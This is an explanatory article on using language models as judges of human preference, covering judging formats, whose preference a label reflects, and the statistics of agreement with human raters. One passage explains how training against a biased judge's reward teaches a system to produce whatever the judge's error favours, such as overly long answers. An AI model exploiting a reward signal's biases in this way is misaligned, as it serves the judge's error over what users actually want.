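# Language models as judges of human preference: general verdicts and predictions for a particular person

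## What a language-model judge is and whose preference it estimates

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used in place of a human rater. It receives a request and one or more answers written by other programs, then picks the better answer or gives an answer a score, such as seven out of ten. Developers use LLM judges because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. A simple program can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but most chatbot requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no key. Older automatic measures count how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, which helps little when two good answers share almost none. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and published prompts that later researchers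 adapted.

### How a judge produces a verdict

A language-model judge is an ordinary model that receives a text prompt and writes a reply containing its verdict. Suppose Maria asks a chatbot what she can cook for dinner with a tin of chickpeas, and two systems answer. One gives a five-line recipe, and the other gives a detailed recipe with quantities, timings, substitutions and advice on leftovers. The most common way to judge them is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees both answers and picks one, or declares a tie if the rules allow it. A script pastes Maria's request and both recipes into a template, labelling the recipes "assistant A" and "assistant B". With Zheng and colleagues' template, the model first writes a short explanation and then a code letter (A, B, or C for a tie). The script finds this letter in the output and records it.

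Much of a judge's standard comes from the instructions given with the two answers. Zheng and colleagues tell the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. For Maria's recipes, depth and detail favour the long one, even though length itself should not count. Newer templates are similar. The pairwise template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation. Neither list includes brevity, so a judge that follows either one closely has a reason to prefer the detailed recipe even without any information about what Maria wants.

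In single-answer scoring, also known as pointwise scoring, the judge sees one recipe at a time and gives it a number, usually from 1 to 10. This requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair when there are many systems. With $n$ systems there are $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs for every question, so twenty systems make 190 pairs but need only twenty scores. But Zheng and colleagues point out that two recipes of slightly different quality may both get an 8, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Researchers can turn scores into pairwise verdicts by declaring the higher-scoring answer the winner. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) does this with scores from 1 to 5, so that one accuracy measure covers both formats. In the listwise format, the judge puts a whole set of answers in order.

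A judge can go wrong because it does not know the right answer. The usual remedy is to put a reference answer, a sample solution, in the prompt beside the answers being judged. For mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues have the judge model solve the problem by itself first and then paste its solution into the judging prompt, because the model could otherwise follow a mistake in one of the answers. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* extends the idea to open-ended requests, where no single answer is correct. For these requests, a reference can supply facts but also bring its writer's taste into the verdict. If a reference recipe runs to two pages, for example, a judge may treat that as the right length for a recipe.

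How researchers handle ties changes what a verdict means. Many judges have a position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To guard against it, Zheng and colleagues run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only when the same answer wins both times. They record contradictory verdicts as a tie. A tie in their data can therefore mean either that the model judged the answers equally good or that its verdict changed with their order. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also runs both orders, but it averages the two results and counts a tie as correct only when the reference verdict is also a tie. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, by He, Qi and colleagues (2026), the model first predicts whether the rater has any preference and, only if so, which answer the rater prefers.

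People often give ratings rather than choices, so researchers also need a rule for turning those ratings into preferences. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) treated two answers as tied if their ratings were within ten points of each other on a hundred-point scale, while other researchers don't allow ties.

### What people do with the verdicts

The most visible use is ranking models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test in which AI systems carry out office projects and hand in finished files. LLM judges then compare two submissions for the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. The firm converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a competitor with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ with probability

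$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Fitting the ratings means finding the numbers under which the recorded verdicts are most probable. Artificial Analysis uses a variant that also estimates how reliable the verdicts are. It draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models made by different companies, which reduces the advantage of a submission whose author belongs to the same model family as the judge.

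Some LLM judges do not measure preference. The same firm uses language models to check whether a submission meets a pass-or-fail criterion and whether a final answer matches the stored correct one. Success at those tasks is not evidence that a model can predict which recipe Maria would like.

Verdicts also serve as training signals. In reinforcement learning, a system writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to write answers that earn higher rewards. The reward can come directly from a judge. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) writes this as $r(x,y) = LM_\phi(x,y)$, meaning that the reward for answer $y$ to instruction $x$ is the score the judge model gives it. An error in the judge matters more here than in a ranking, because training pushes the system towards answers that the error favours. If the judge overrates detail, the trained system will learn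 to send Maria long recipes.

A judge may also evaluate personalised systems, which adapt their answers to the individual user. Developers ought to ask the user whether such a system suits them, but research on personalisation often relies on simulated users, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRISM-X*. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) bases its whole benchmark on choice probabilities from the model gpt-6-luna. The researchers give the model each comparison in four versions, covering both orders of the answers and both ways of labelling them, and sample four choices from each version. In a set-up like this, the judge's output is itself the label, and there is no human label to compare it with.

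### Whose preference

Several groups of people shaped the preferences used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes them in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?". About forty contractors compared the model's answers, following instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's customers sent the requests, and the contractors could not see the situation from which a request came. The researchers also changed the instructions, telling contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor could therefore prefer different answers at the two stages even if their own taste had not changed.

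Dong and colleagues distinguish two ways of evaluating personalised systems. In first-person evaluation, the people for whom a system is personalised evaluate it according to their own preferences and values. In third-person evaluation, outside annotators assess the personalisation from a description of the person. We can apply the same distinction to single judgements. A first-person label is a preference stated by the person whose preference is at issue, and a third-person label is a judgement by an outside annotator. It makes sense to count judgements of general quality made with nobody particular in mind, like those of the InstructGPT contractors, as third-person labels too.

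The question a judge answers is separate from who supplied the human label, but the phrase "matches human preference" doesn't distinguish the two. A judge gives a general verdict when it decides which response is better, with no particular person in mind. It makes a person-specific prediction when it decides which response a particular person would prefer, usually with the help of a record of past choices or a profile (a description of the person, which papers often call a persona). Either kind of label can be used with either kind of question.

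| Source of the human label | General verdict: which recipe is better? | Person-specific prediction: which recipe would Maria choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria (first-person label) | Maria picks the short recipe for her own dinner. The judge knows nothing about her and names the better recipe. | Maria picks the short recipe. The judge reads her profile or her past choices and predicts her pick. |
| An outside annotator (third-person label) | An annotator who knows nothing about Maria calls the detailed recipe better. The judge answers the same question. | An annotator reads Maria's profile and guesses that she would pick the short recipe. The judge reads the same profile and makes its own guess. |

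Zheng and colleagues have both kinds of data in the left-hand column. For their MT-bench test, 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers to eighty prepared questions that none of them had needed to ask. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. The judge's task is the same in both cases, but a visitor who votes for a short recipe over a detailed one is choosing their own dinner. If the judge picks the detailed recipe, it has not necessarily judged badly, because it assessed the recipes in general and the visitor chose the one that suited them that evening.

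*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is the standard source of first-person labels for predicting what a particular person prefers. Its 1,500 participants filled in a survey about themselves, talked with language models on topics they chose and rated the replies. Dong and colleagues give the judge a participant's profile, with entries such as age, education and religion, and ask it to predict which reply that participant rated higher. *EpiPersona* (2026) includes a prompt that instead shows the judge earlier pairs of replies with the user's choices marked, followed by a new pair.

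The lower right-hand cell is the easiest to misread because the question is personal but the label is third-person, with an outside annotator predicting a described user's choice. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) have LLM judges compare two answers to a programming problem from the point of view of a described user, such as a beginner, and six graduate students do the same task as a check. The researchers wrote the descriptions in that check themselves, so there is no actual beginner to ask. When a student and the judge agree, they have read the description in the same way, but an actual beginner might still disagree with them. Dong and colleagues also hired outside annotators to guess the choices of described people, but those people were real and had already answered, so the researchers could check both the annotators' and the judge's guesses against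 those answers.

A label is first-person when it comes from the person whose preference the judge is trying to predict, whatever the conversation is about. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators compared replies in ready-made conversations from a public dataset. Their verdicts are still first-person labels, because the judge's task was to predict each annotator's own verdict. If an annotator named Tom calls the detailed recipe better, his verdict is a first-person label in a study of Tom's preferences but a third-person label in a study of what suits Maria.

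A prompt's wording can also make it unclear whose preference the judge is estimating. The default prompt in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) asks for the completion that "the human judge is more likely to prefer", and has the model speculate about that person's tastes without giving it a profile. This is worded as a prediction about one person, but if the model has only Maria's one line about chickpeas, it can do little more than guess what people who write such lines tend to like. How personal the prediction is depends on how much information about the person the prompt contains.

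### Which judge

The age of the judge also matters. Much of the best-known evidence comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and from models then called "GPT-4-class", meaning roughly as capable as GPT-4. For about a year, no other model reached that level. On 8 March 2024 the software developer Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, counted four new models, from four companies, that scored near or above it. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, reported that by the end of that year eighteen organisations had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and that he could run a GPT-4-class model on his laptop. Even research papers used the label loosely. The judge that Dong and colleagues call GPT-4 appears to be GPT-4o, a successor from May 2024.

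Today's judges are much stronger than those of 2023 and 2024. The panel that Artificial Analysis uses for pairwise comparisons consists of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all several generations past GPT-4. Two findings that shaped the field come from the older judges: GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another, and predictions from a profile were less accurate. Figures like these should be reported alongside newer ones. Some recent papers still use older models. Kirk and colleagues simulated their users with GPT-4o in a paper of May 2026, and in July He and colleagues used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024.

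## What an agreement rate can and cannot show

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. This finding compares two agreement rates, each the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. A judge can exceed the rate of agreement between people by always choosing the more popular answer, even if it has no information about the people whose verdicts it matches. The finding therefore does not establish that GPT-4 can judge what people want as well as another person would.

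### How a judge can beat human agreement

Suppose many people compare answers A and B, with no option of a tie, and a share $p$ of them prefers A. Two people drawn at random both prefer A with probability $p^2$ and both prefer B with probability $(1-p)^2$. If $E$ stands for the average over all items, their expected agreement is

$$H = E[p^2 + (1-p)^2].$$

Now replace one of the two people with a majority predictor, an idealised judge that always picks the answer most people prefer. It agrees with a random person whenever that person is in the majority, so its expected agreement is

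$$M = E[\max(p,\,1-p)].$$

$M$ is never smaller than $H$. If $m$ is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, the difference on a single item is

$$m - [m^2 + (1-m)^2] = (1-m)(2m-1),$$

and neither factor can be negative, because $m$ lies between one half and one. The two rates are equal only when everybody agrees or opinion splits exactly in half. The gap is widest, at 12.5 percentage points, when three-quarters of people prefer the same answer.

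An invented example shows the size of the effect. Nearly everyone prefers the same answer on 60 of 100 items, and opinion is divided on the other 40.

| Items | Two random people agree | Majority predictor agrees with a random person |
|---|---|---|
| 60 items with $p = 0.95$ | 90.5% | 95% |
| 40 items with $p = 0.60$ | 52% | 60% |
| All 100 items | 75.1% | 81% |

The majority predictor beats human-human agreement by almost six points, even though it would give Maria and Tom the same answer on every item. Beating human-human agreement therefore doesn't show that a judge has any information about individuals.

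Zheng and colleagues illustrated this problem with three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that picks A matches two of the three voters. They therefore also measured how often the majority verdict matches a single person's, and treated that rate as the upper limit for GPT-4. On MT-bench, with ties left out, the limit was 90%. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

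The same thing happens when people share one taste but apply it unreliably. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who labelled each item at random, with the same probabilities. A simple statistical model trained on their labels learned which label was more probable and always gave that one. The model scored 0.67 against the annotators on F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. In further simulations, the model could score lower than the annotators when their labels depended on a variable it was not given.

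Contested items make a judge look better than it is. If two people disagree about which of two answers is better, a coin flip will match one of them. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends reporting results separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't. In one of its tests, five people had labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a scale that corrects for chance, the model Claude 3 Sonnet scored 0.72 against the majority label, slightly above the 0.70 that people scored among themselves. Yet it missed 11% of the items on which all five people had given the same label. Those items were selected because people agreed on them, so people were certain to outscore the model there, but disagreement among people can't explain the model's errors.

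### Separating taste from noise

In the invented example, the majority predictor misses 19% of verdicts. Some of these misses come from stable personal taste. For example, Tom may always prefer a short recipe when most people want the detailed one. Other misses are noise, which occurs when someone misreads an answer, clicks the wrong button or has no real preference that day. A judge that knew Tom well could correct the first kind of miss but not the second.

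Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimate the noise from how often people contradict themselves. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they could judge the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Let $e$ be the chance that a single verdict differs from the primary label. With two possible verdicts and independent errors, a person repeats a verdict either by being right both times or by making the same error twice. Repeat consistency $c$, the rate at which people give the same verdict when asked again, is therefore

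$$c = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}.$$

If people repeat their own verdict 92% of the time, their error rate is about 4.2%. A perfect personal judge, one that always gave the person's primary label, would then match about 95.8% of their recorded verdicts. This ceiling is higher than 92% because only the person's verdict can contain an error, whereas either verdict can when people are compared with themselves.

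The missing 19 points now split into about 14.8 points of stable taste and 4.2 points of noise. Nearly all the improvement a personal judge could make over the majority predictor is on the 40 contested items, which account for 14.3 of the 14.8 points. On the other 60, the majority predictor already scores 95%.

Only repeat labelling, which means asking the same person the same question again, can reveal this split. Human-human agreement could be the same 75.1% if everyone had the same taste and all the disagreement came from noise. In that case, Tom would agree with his own earlier verdicts no more often than with Maria's, so repeat consistency would also be 75.1%. The majority predictor, at 81%, would already predict each person's verdicts as well as any judge could.

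If Tom remembers his first answer and repeats it, the estimated ceiling will be too high. If his taste has changed between the two sessions, the formula counts the change as noise, even though a well-informed judge might have predicted it. A single error rate for all items is a simplification. Gordon and colleagues expect more self-contradiction on contested items, so they group items by how much people disagree about them and estimate the rate for each group.

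Few studies measure how often people repeat their own preferences between model answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer was written with access to stored facts about them and the other without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

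Putting 68% into the formula gives an error rate of 20% and a ceiling of 80% for a perfect personal judge. For the "much better" choices, the ceiling is about 85%. These estimates are rough, since with 75 comparisons the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 57% to 79%, even before accounting for the comparisons coming from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change although the formula assumes only two verdicts. Both answers in each pair came from the same strong model, so people may well be more consistent when one answer is plainly worse. But 92% still looks optimistic for close comparisons, and a judge that predicts 75% of such choices correctly may be nearer to its limit than it seems.

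The "human consistency" baseline in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) mixes noise with differences in taste, because different annotators judged the two orders of each pair. It therefore doesn't measure how consistent each person is. He and colleagues did not ask their annotators to repeat any judgments, and they list this as a limitation because a repeat test would have supplied a ceiling. Asking people to confirm a recorded choice is a poor substitute, since annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences.

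People can give the same verdicts each time they are asked and still be judging different things from one another. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper about training models on human feedback, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. The annotators' disagreement would look like a difference in taste, even though a clearer question might have removed it.

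### Chance, common answers and ties

Two raters who guess at random between A and B still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

in which the raters' actual rate of agreement is $p_o$ and the rate that chance alone would produce is $p_e$. An agreement of 85% against a chance level of 50% gives $(0.85-0.50)/(1-0.50) = 0.70$, meaning that the raters achieved 70% of the possible improvement over chance. At the same chance level, the two people in the invented example have a kappa of 0.50 and the majority predictor has 0.62. Kappa changes the scale but leaves the majority predictor ahead.

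The same verdicts can score well or badly depending on how chance agreement is estimated. Elangovan and colleagues examined 26 MT-bench comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the weaker model Alpaca-13B in which the human raters were unanimous. GPT-4 matched the raters 85% of the time. A version of kappa that treats A, B and a tie as equally likely gives 0.77. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that estimates chance from the verdicts themselves, gives −0.05, slightly worse than guessing. The raters had preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of these comparisons, so a judge could match them most of the time just by always choosing GPT-3.5.

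Kappa sometimes cannot be computed. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 400 stored user preferences and marked every one as still valid. Observed and chance agreement were both 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave benchmark questions one of two labels and agreed on 89% of pairwise checks, but kappa was only 0.25, which implies chance agreement of about 85%. When chance agreement is this high, a low kappa means that the raters agreed too little on the rarer label, or that it appeared too seldom, to establish that they can recognise it.

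An agreement rate is easier to interpret when it is reported with the score a judge would get by always giving the same answer. SummEval is a dataset of human ratings of news summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators, reports that 88% of SummEval's fluency ratings are fives. A program that always answered 5 would therefore match 88% of those ratings.

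Person-specific predictions can be compared with several such baselines, some harder to beat than others. He and colleagues asked annotators which of two replies was less harmful and allowed "neutral" as a verdict. Random guessing among the three verdicts scores 33%, but neutral made up 43.9% of the labels, so always answering "neutral" would score about 44%. LLM judges with no information about the annotator averaged 45.2%, about 12 points above random guessing but only about 1 point above always answering "neutral". A harder baseline predicts each annotator's own most frequent verdict. If Tom answers "neutral" most of the time, a judge can score well on him by learning that habit, without learning what he likes in a reply.

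Another baseline in the same study predicts the majority verdict of the annotators who judged an item. He and colleagues separately examine the items on which an annotator departed from this majority, about a fifth of the total. The majority baseline scores zero on these items by construction, so any correct prediction must come from something other than the majority verdict. Some will be lucky guesses, so the result on these items needs its own comparison with chance.

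Dropping ties usually raises agreement, and it can hide differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts with about 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. When ties counted as a third verdict, GPT-4 matched the visitor's vote 64% of the time and an early Claude model did so 53% of the time. After the researchers removed every item that either the judge or the visitor had called a tie, the figures rose to 87% and 84%, and the gap shrank from eleven points to three. GPT-4's new figure covers 1,944 votes, while Claude's covers only 1,475, because Claude gave fewer clear verdicts. Removing ties also raised the agreement expected by chance from 33% to 50%.

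How ties are counted still matters with newer judges. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas that AI systems had generated. Two people gave exactly the same verdict 44.0% of the time, while a person and a model did so 63.7% to 65.0% of the time. If only opposite preferences count as disagreement, two people agreed in 90.0% of cases, and a person and a model in 90.0% to 92.7%. Almost all of the gap in exact agreement came from the way people used ties.

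### Single verdicts and rankings

A judge can rank two models correctly while getting many single comparisons wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y in 60% of 1,000 comparisons, and a judge gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time, whichever model should have won. The judge awards X 70% of its true wins and 30% of Y's, so X's measured win rate is

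$$0.70 \times 0.60 + 0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.54.$$

The lead has shrunk, but with 1,000 independent comparisons X would still come out ahead about 99% of the time. If all 300 errors fell on comparisons that X should have won, however, its win rate would drop to 30% and the ranking would reverse, even though the agreement rate would still be 70%. The direction of the errors therefore affects a ranking as well as their number, and a consistent preference for long answers could distort it more than a larger number of random errors.

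A judge can also be worse at individual verdicts but closer on the win rate. Elangovan and colleagues examined 38 MT-bench comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The majority of human raters preferred GPT-4 in 53% of them. As judges, Claude 3 Sonnet preferred GPT-4 in 45% and GPT-4 did so in 74%. Yet Sonnet agreed with the human majority on only 50% of the individual comparisons, while GPT-4 agreed on 61%. The sample is small, but it shows why an accurate win rate is weak evidence that a judge can tell what anyone prefers in a particular case.

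Rankings also require human ratings that distinguish between the systems. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval because three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries from 16 systems. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

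The crowdworkers rated consistently, with each one's ratings having a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, so nobody could have used them to rank the systems. The system explained about 1% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Narayanan tested only one dataset, and the experts, unlike the crowd, saw one another's scores before a second round, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Even so, an agreement rate applies to a judge and a particular group of raters, and would need checking again for a different group.

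### Why information about the person should matter

A judge that sees only a request and two answers can do no better than predict the majority's choice. In the invented example this limits it to 81%, however capable the model is. To get closer to 95.8%, it needs information that distinguishes one person from another, such as a profile or a record of past choices. If $Z$ stands for that information, the highest achievable agreement is

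$$E[\max(P(A \mid Z),\; 1 - P(A \mid Z))],$$

where $P(A \mid Z)$ is the share of people with the same information who prefer A on the item in question. This is never lower than the majority predictor's score, but it can be equal to it.

Information about a person makes a judge's best prediction more accurate only when it changes which answer is more likely for at least some people. Suppose 60% of people prefer a detailed recipe to a short one. If age divides them into two equal groups, in which 70% and 50% prefer the detailed recipe, age is related to taste but doesn't improve the prediction. The detailed recipe is still at least as good a guess for both groups, so accuracy stays at 60%. If past choices instead divide the same people into two equal groups in which 90% and 30% prefer the detailed recipe, the judge should predict the short recipe for the second group, and its accuracy rises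 to 80%.

This suggests that general verdicts need only knowledge of shared taste, which a language model can learn from its training data, while predictions for a particular person also need information about that person, which a stronger model doesn't have unless someone supplies it. If so, newer judges should agree more closely with the majority on general verdicts, but predictions from a short profile should improve much less. A person's past choices should help mainly on contested items, and the benefit should disappear if the judge receives someone else's record instead. This hypothesis would be doubtful if stronger judges, given only a few demographic facts, predicted individual choices much more accurately than one could by assuming that everyone agrees with the majority. It would also be doubtful if detailed personal records didn't improve predictions even where repeat labelling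 had shown that people's tastes were stable.

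## Judging which answer is better in general: agreement with experts, crowds and chatbot users

Language model judges agree well with people when one answer is clearly better than the other, but much less when the answers are similar in quality. If general verdicts need only knowledge of shared taste, language models should be good at giving them, and newer models should be better than GPT-4. There is little evidence so far that newer models have closed the gap on answers of similar quality.

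### GPT-4 against experts and chatbot users

Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 MT-bench questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has two turns, a request and a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The 58 expert raters cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of the models' answers. For Chatbot Arena, the researchers drew a random sample of 3,000 votes from the roughly 30,000 that visitors had cast.

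| | GPT-4 and a person, ties counted | Two people, ties counted | GPT-4 and a person, no ties | Two people, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench, first turn | 66% | 63% | 85% | 81% |
| MT-bench, second turn | 66% | 67% | 85% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena | 64% | not measured | 87% | not measured |

In the best-known comparison, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures cover only the first turn and leave out ties. With ties counted, GPT-4's agreement rate is three points higher than the experts' on the first turn and one point lower on the second.

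Most mismatches involve a tie. On the first turn, GPT-4 preferred the answer the expert had rejected in about 10% of comparisons, and two experts preferred opposite answers in about 13%. In another 24%, both between GPT-4 and an expert and between two experts, only one of the two judges declared a tie. The 85% agreement rate, which leaves out ties, covers only 859 of 1,343 first-turn votes. It also leaves out every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, because these count as ties.

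The experts had nearly the same instructions as GPT-4. Their screen listed the criteria in GPT-4's prompt and asked them to use the tie button sparingly. Some of the agreement may therefore come from using the same criteria rather than from having similar taste. GPT-4 agreed even more often with the researchers, who had written the prompt. It matched 92% of their first-turn votes without ties, although there were only 201 of these.

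When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. Experts called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Many of the original votes may not have been firm, or a fluent explanation may persuade a reader who had preferred the other answer, but the results don't show which.

GPT-4 also agreed with people more often when one model was much better than the other. Agreement rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Many of the pairs were unequal, since nine of the fifteen pairings of the six models include LLaMA-13B or Alpaca-13B. GPT-4 scored these two models 2.6 and 4.5 out of 10 on average, and its own answers 9.0. If half the comparisons in a test were close, with 70% agreement, and half were lopsided, with 100% agreement, the overall figure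 would be 85%. A developer choosing between two versions of the same chatbot should expect something nearer to 70%.

The Chatbot Arena figures compare GPT-4's general verdicts with visitors' first-person labels, yet agreement excluding ties was slightly higher than on MT-bench. GPT-4 chose the answer that the visitor had rejected in only about 8% of all 3,066 comparisons. In another 28%, only one of them declared a tie.

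This is a good result for a judge with no information about individuals, but the candidates ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models such as Dolly-12B. Nearly everyone rejects a bad answer, whatever their taste, so the result is weaker evidence about choices between two good answers. Only one person voted on each conversation, so there is no rate of agreement between people to compare with the 87%.

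Other researchers soon applied LLM judges more widely. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) has them simulate the human feedback developers use to train chatbots. Its requests came from instruction datasets rather than from people using a chatbot. JUDGE-BENCH (Bavaresco and colleagues, 2024) compares LLM judges with people on 20 language tasks, and agreement varied widely by task and by model.

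*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists both projects in a review of the evidence and concludes that well-prompted judges are "at or above the inter-annotator agreement ceiling" in subjective domains. For support, it cites Zheng and colleagues as finding that GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more often than individual people did. But in their first-turn MT-bench results, GPT-4 matched the majority verdict less often than individual experts did (67% against 81% with ties counted, and 85% against 90% without). The human figures are raised by the fact that each expert's own vote counted toward the majority, but these results still don't show GPT-4 above the ceiling.

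### Newer judges and closer answers

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected first-person votes on a much harder kind of comparison. Users uploaded their own data and described the analysis they wanted. Two AI agents did the work, each taking about 12 minutes on average and typically producing a report of about 13 pages. The user picked the better result without knowing which models produced the reports, and could not declare a tie. Three current models then judged 500 of these pairs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the user's choice 67.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna 66.2%.

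These figures are about 20 points below GPT-4's 87% on Chatbot Arena, but the gap doesn't mean the newer models are worse judges. DSArena users had to choose even when they had no real preference, whereas the 87% excludes such cases. The researchers also limited the competing models to those that could reliably complete an analysis. Nobody asked the users to vote twice, so the highest agreement a judge could reach is unknown. If they repeated only 68% of their choices, like the ChatGPT users, even a perfect personal judge would match only about 80% of their votes.

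Simply picking the report with more figures predicted users' choices about as well as the judges did. Among the 500 pairs, users chose that report 69.7% of the time when the numbers of figures differed. That result may be partly luck, because the number of figures was the best of nine features the researchers examined, and across all 2,038 votes on the site the report with more figures won only 57.2% of the time. But across all those votes, the report that took longer to produce won 69.3% of the time. Agreement of 67% is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell what a user wants from an analysis.

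The judges also differed from the users in a consistent direction. They chose the report with more figures only 56.7% of the time, and their explanations emphasised validation and statistical support. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these, while users chose it in 40.5%. The judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, so this isn't an independent test of accuracy. Still, some users probably preferred an attractive report with a mistake in it, and a judge that catches the mistake will assess the analysis better but predict those users' votes less well.

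Other recent studies again find that language model judges agree with people more often than people agree with each other. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) used 175 pairs of conversations in which a customer books a hotel or a restaurant through an assistant. Two annotators per pair decided which assistant the customer would have found more satisfying. The customer was a language model with an assigned personality, so these are third-person labels that don't measure any real customer's satisfaction. The judges were Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini.

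With ties counted, a judge and a person agreed 59.0% of the time on average, and two people agreed 47.4% of the time. Without ties, the figures were 76.3% and 65.1%. The annotators declared a tie in 22% of their ratings, compared with 0.6% for Gemma 4 and 7.4% for GPT-5-mini, which explains much of the difference between the two sets of figures. Each rate compares two single verdicts, so the rates for judges and people can be compared directly. But a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other simply by giving the more popular answer, as a majority predictor does. The judges do seem to have given the popular answer, because the two annotators agreed with each other against a judge in only 7 or 8 of the 175 pairs.

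*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger lead for the model, but most of it disappears in a like-for-like comparison. In the study, 288 participants read pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose the more persuasive one. They could not declare a tie. Each of the 50 pairs received nearly 60 verdicts. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72.0% of the pairs, while two participants agreed with each other 56.0% of the time.

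The 72.0% compares the judge with a majority, and the 56.0% compares one person with another. On average, 65.2% of participants were on the majority side of a pair. If the judge was equally likely to side with the majority on close pairs and on lopsided ones, it would match a randomly chosen participant

$$0.720 \times 0.652 + 0.280 \times 0.348 \approx 0.57$$

of the time. The true figure is probably a point or two higher, because the judge did somewhat better on pairs where people agreed more strongly. That is close to the 56.0% for two people and well below the 65.2% that a majority predictor would score. With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 72.0% runs from about 58% to 83%.

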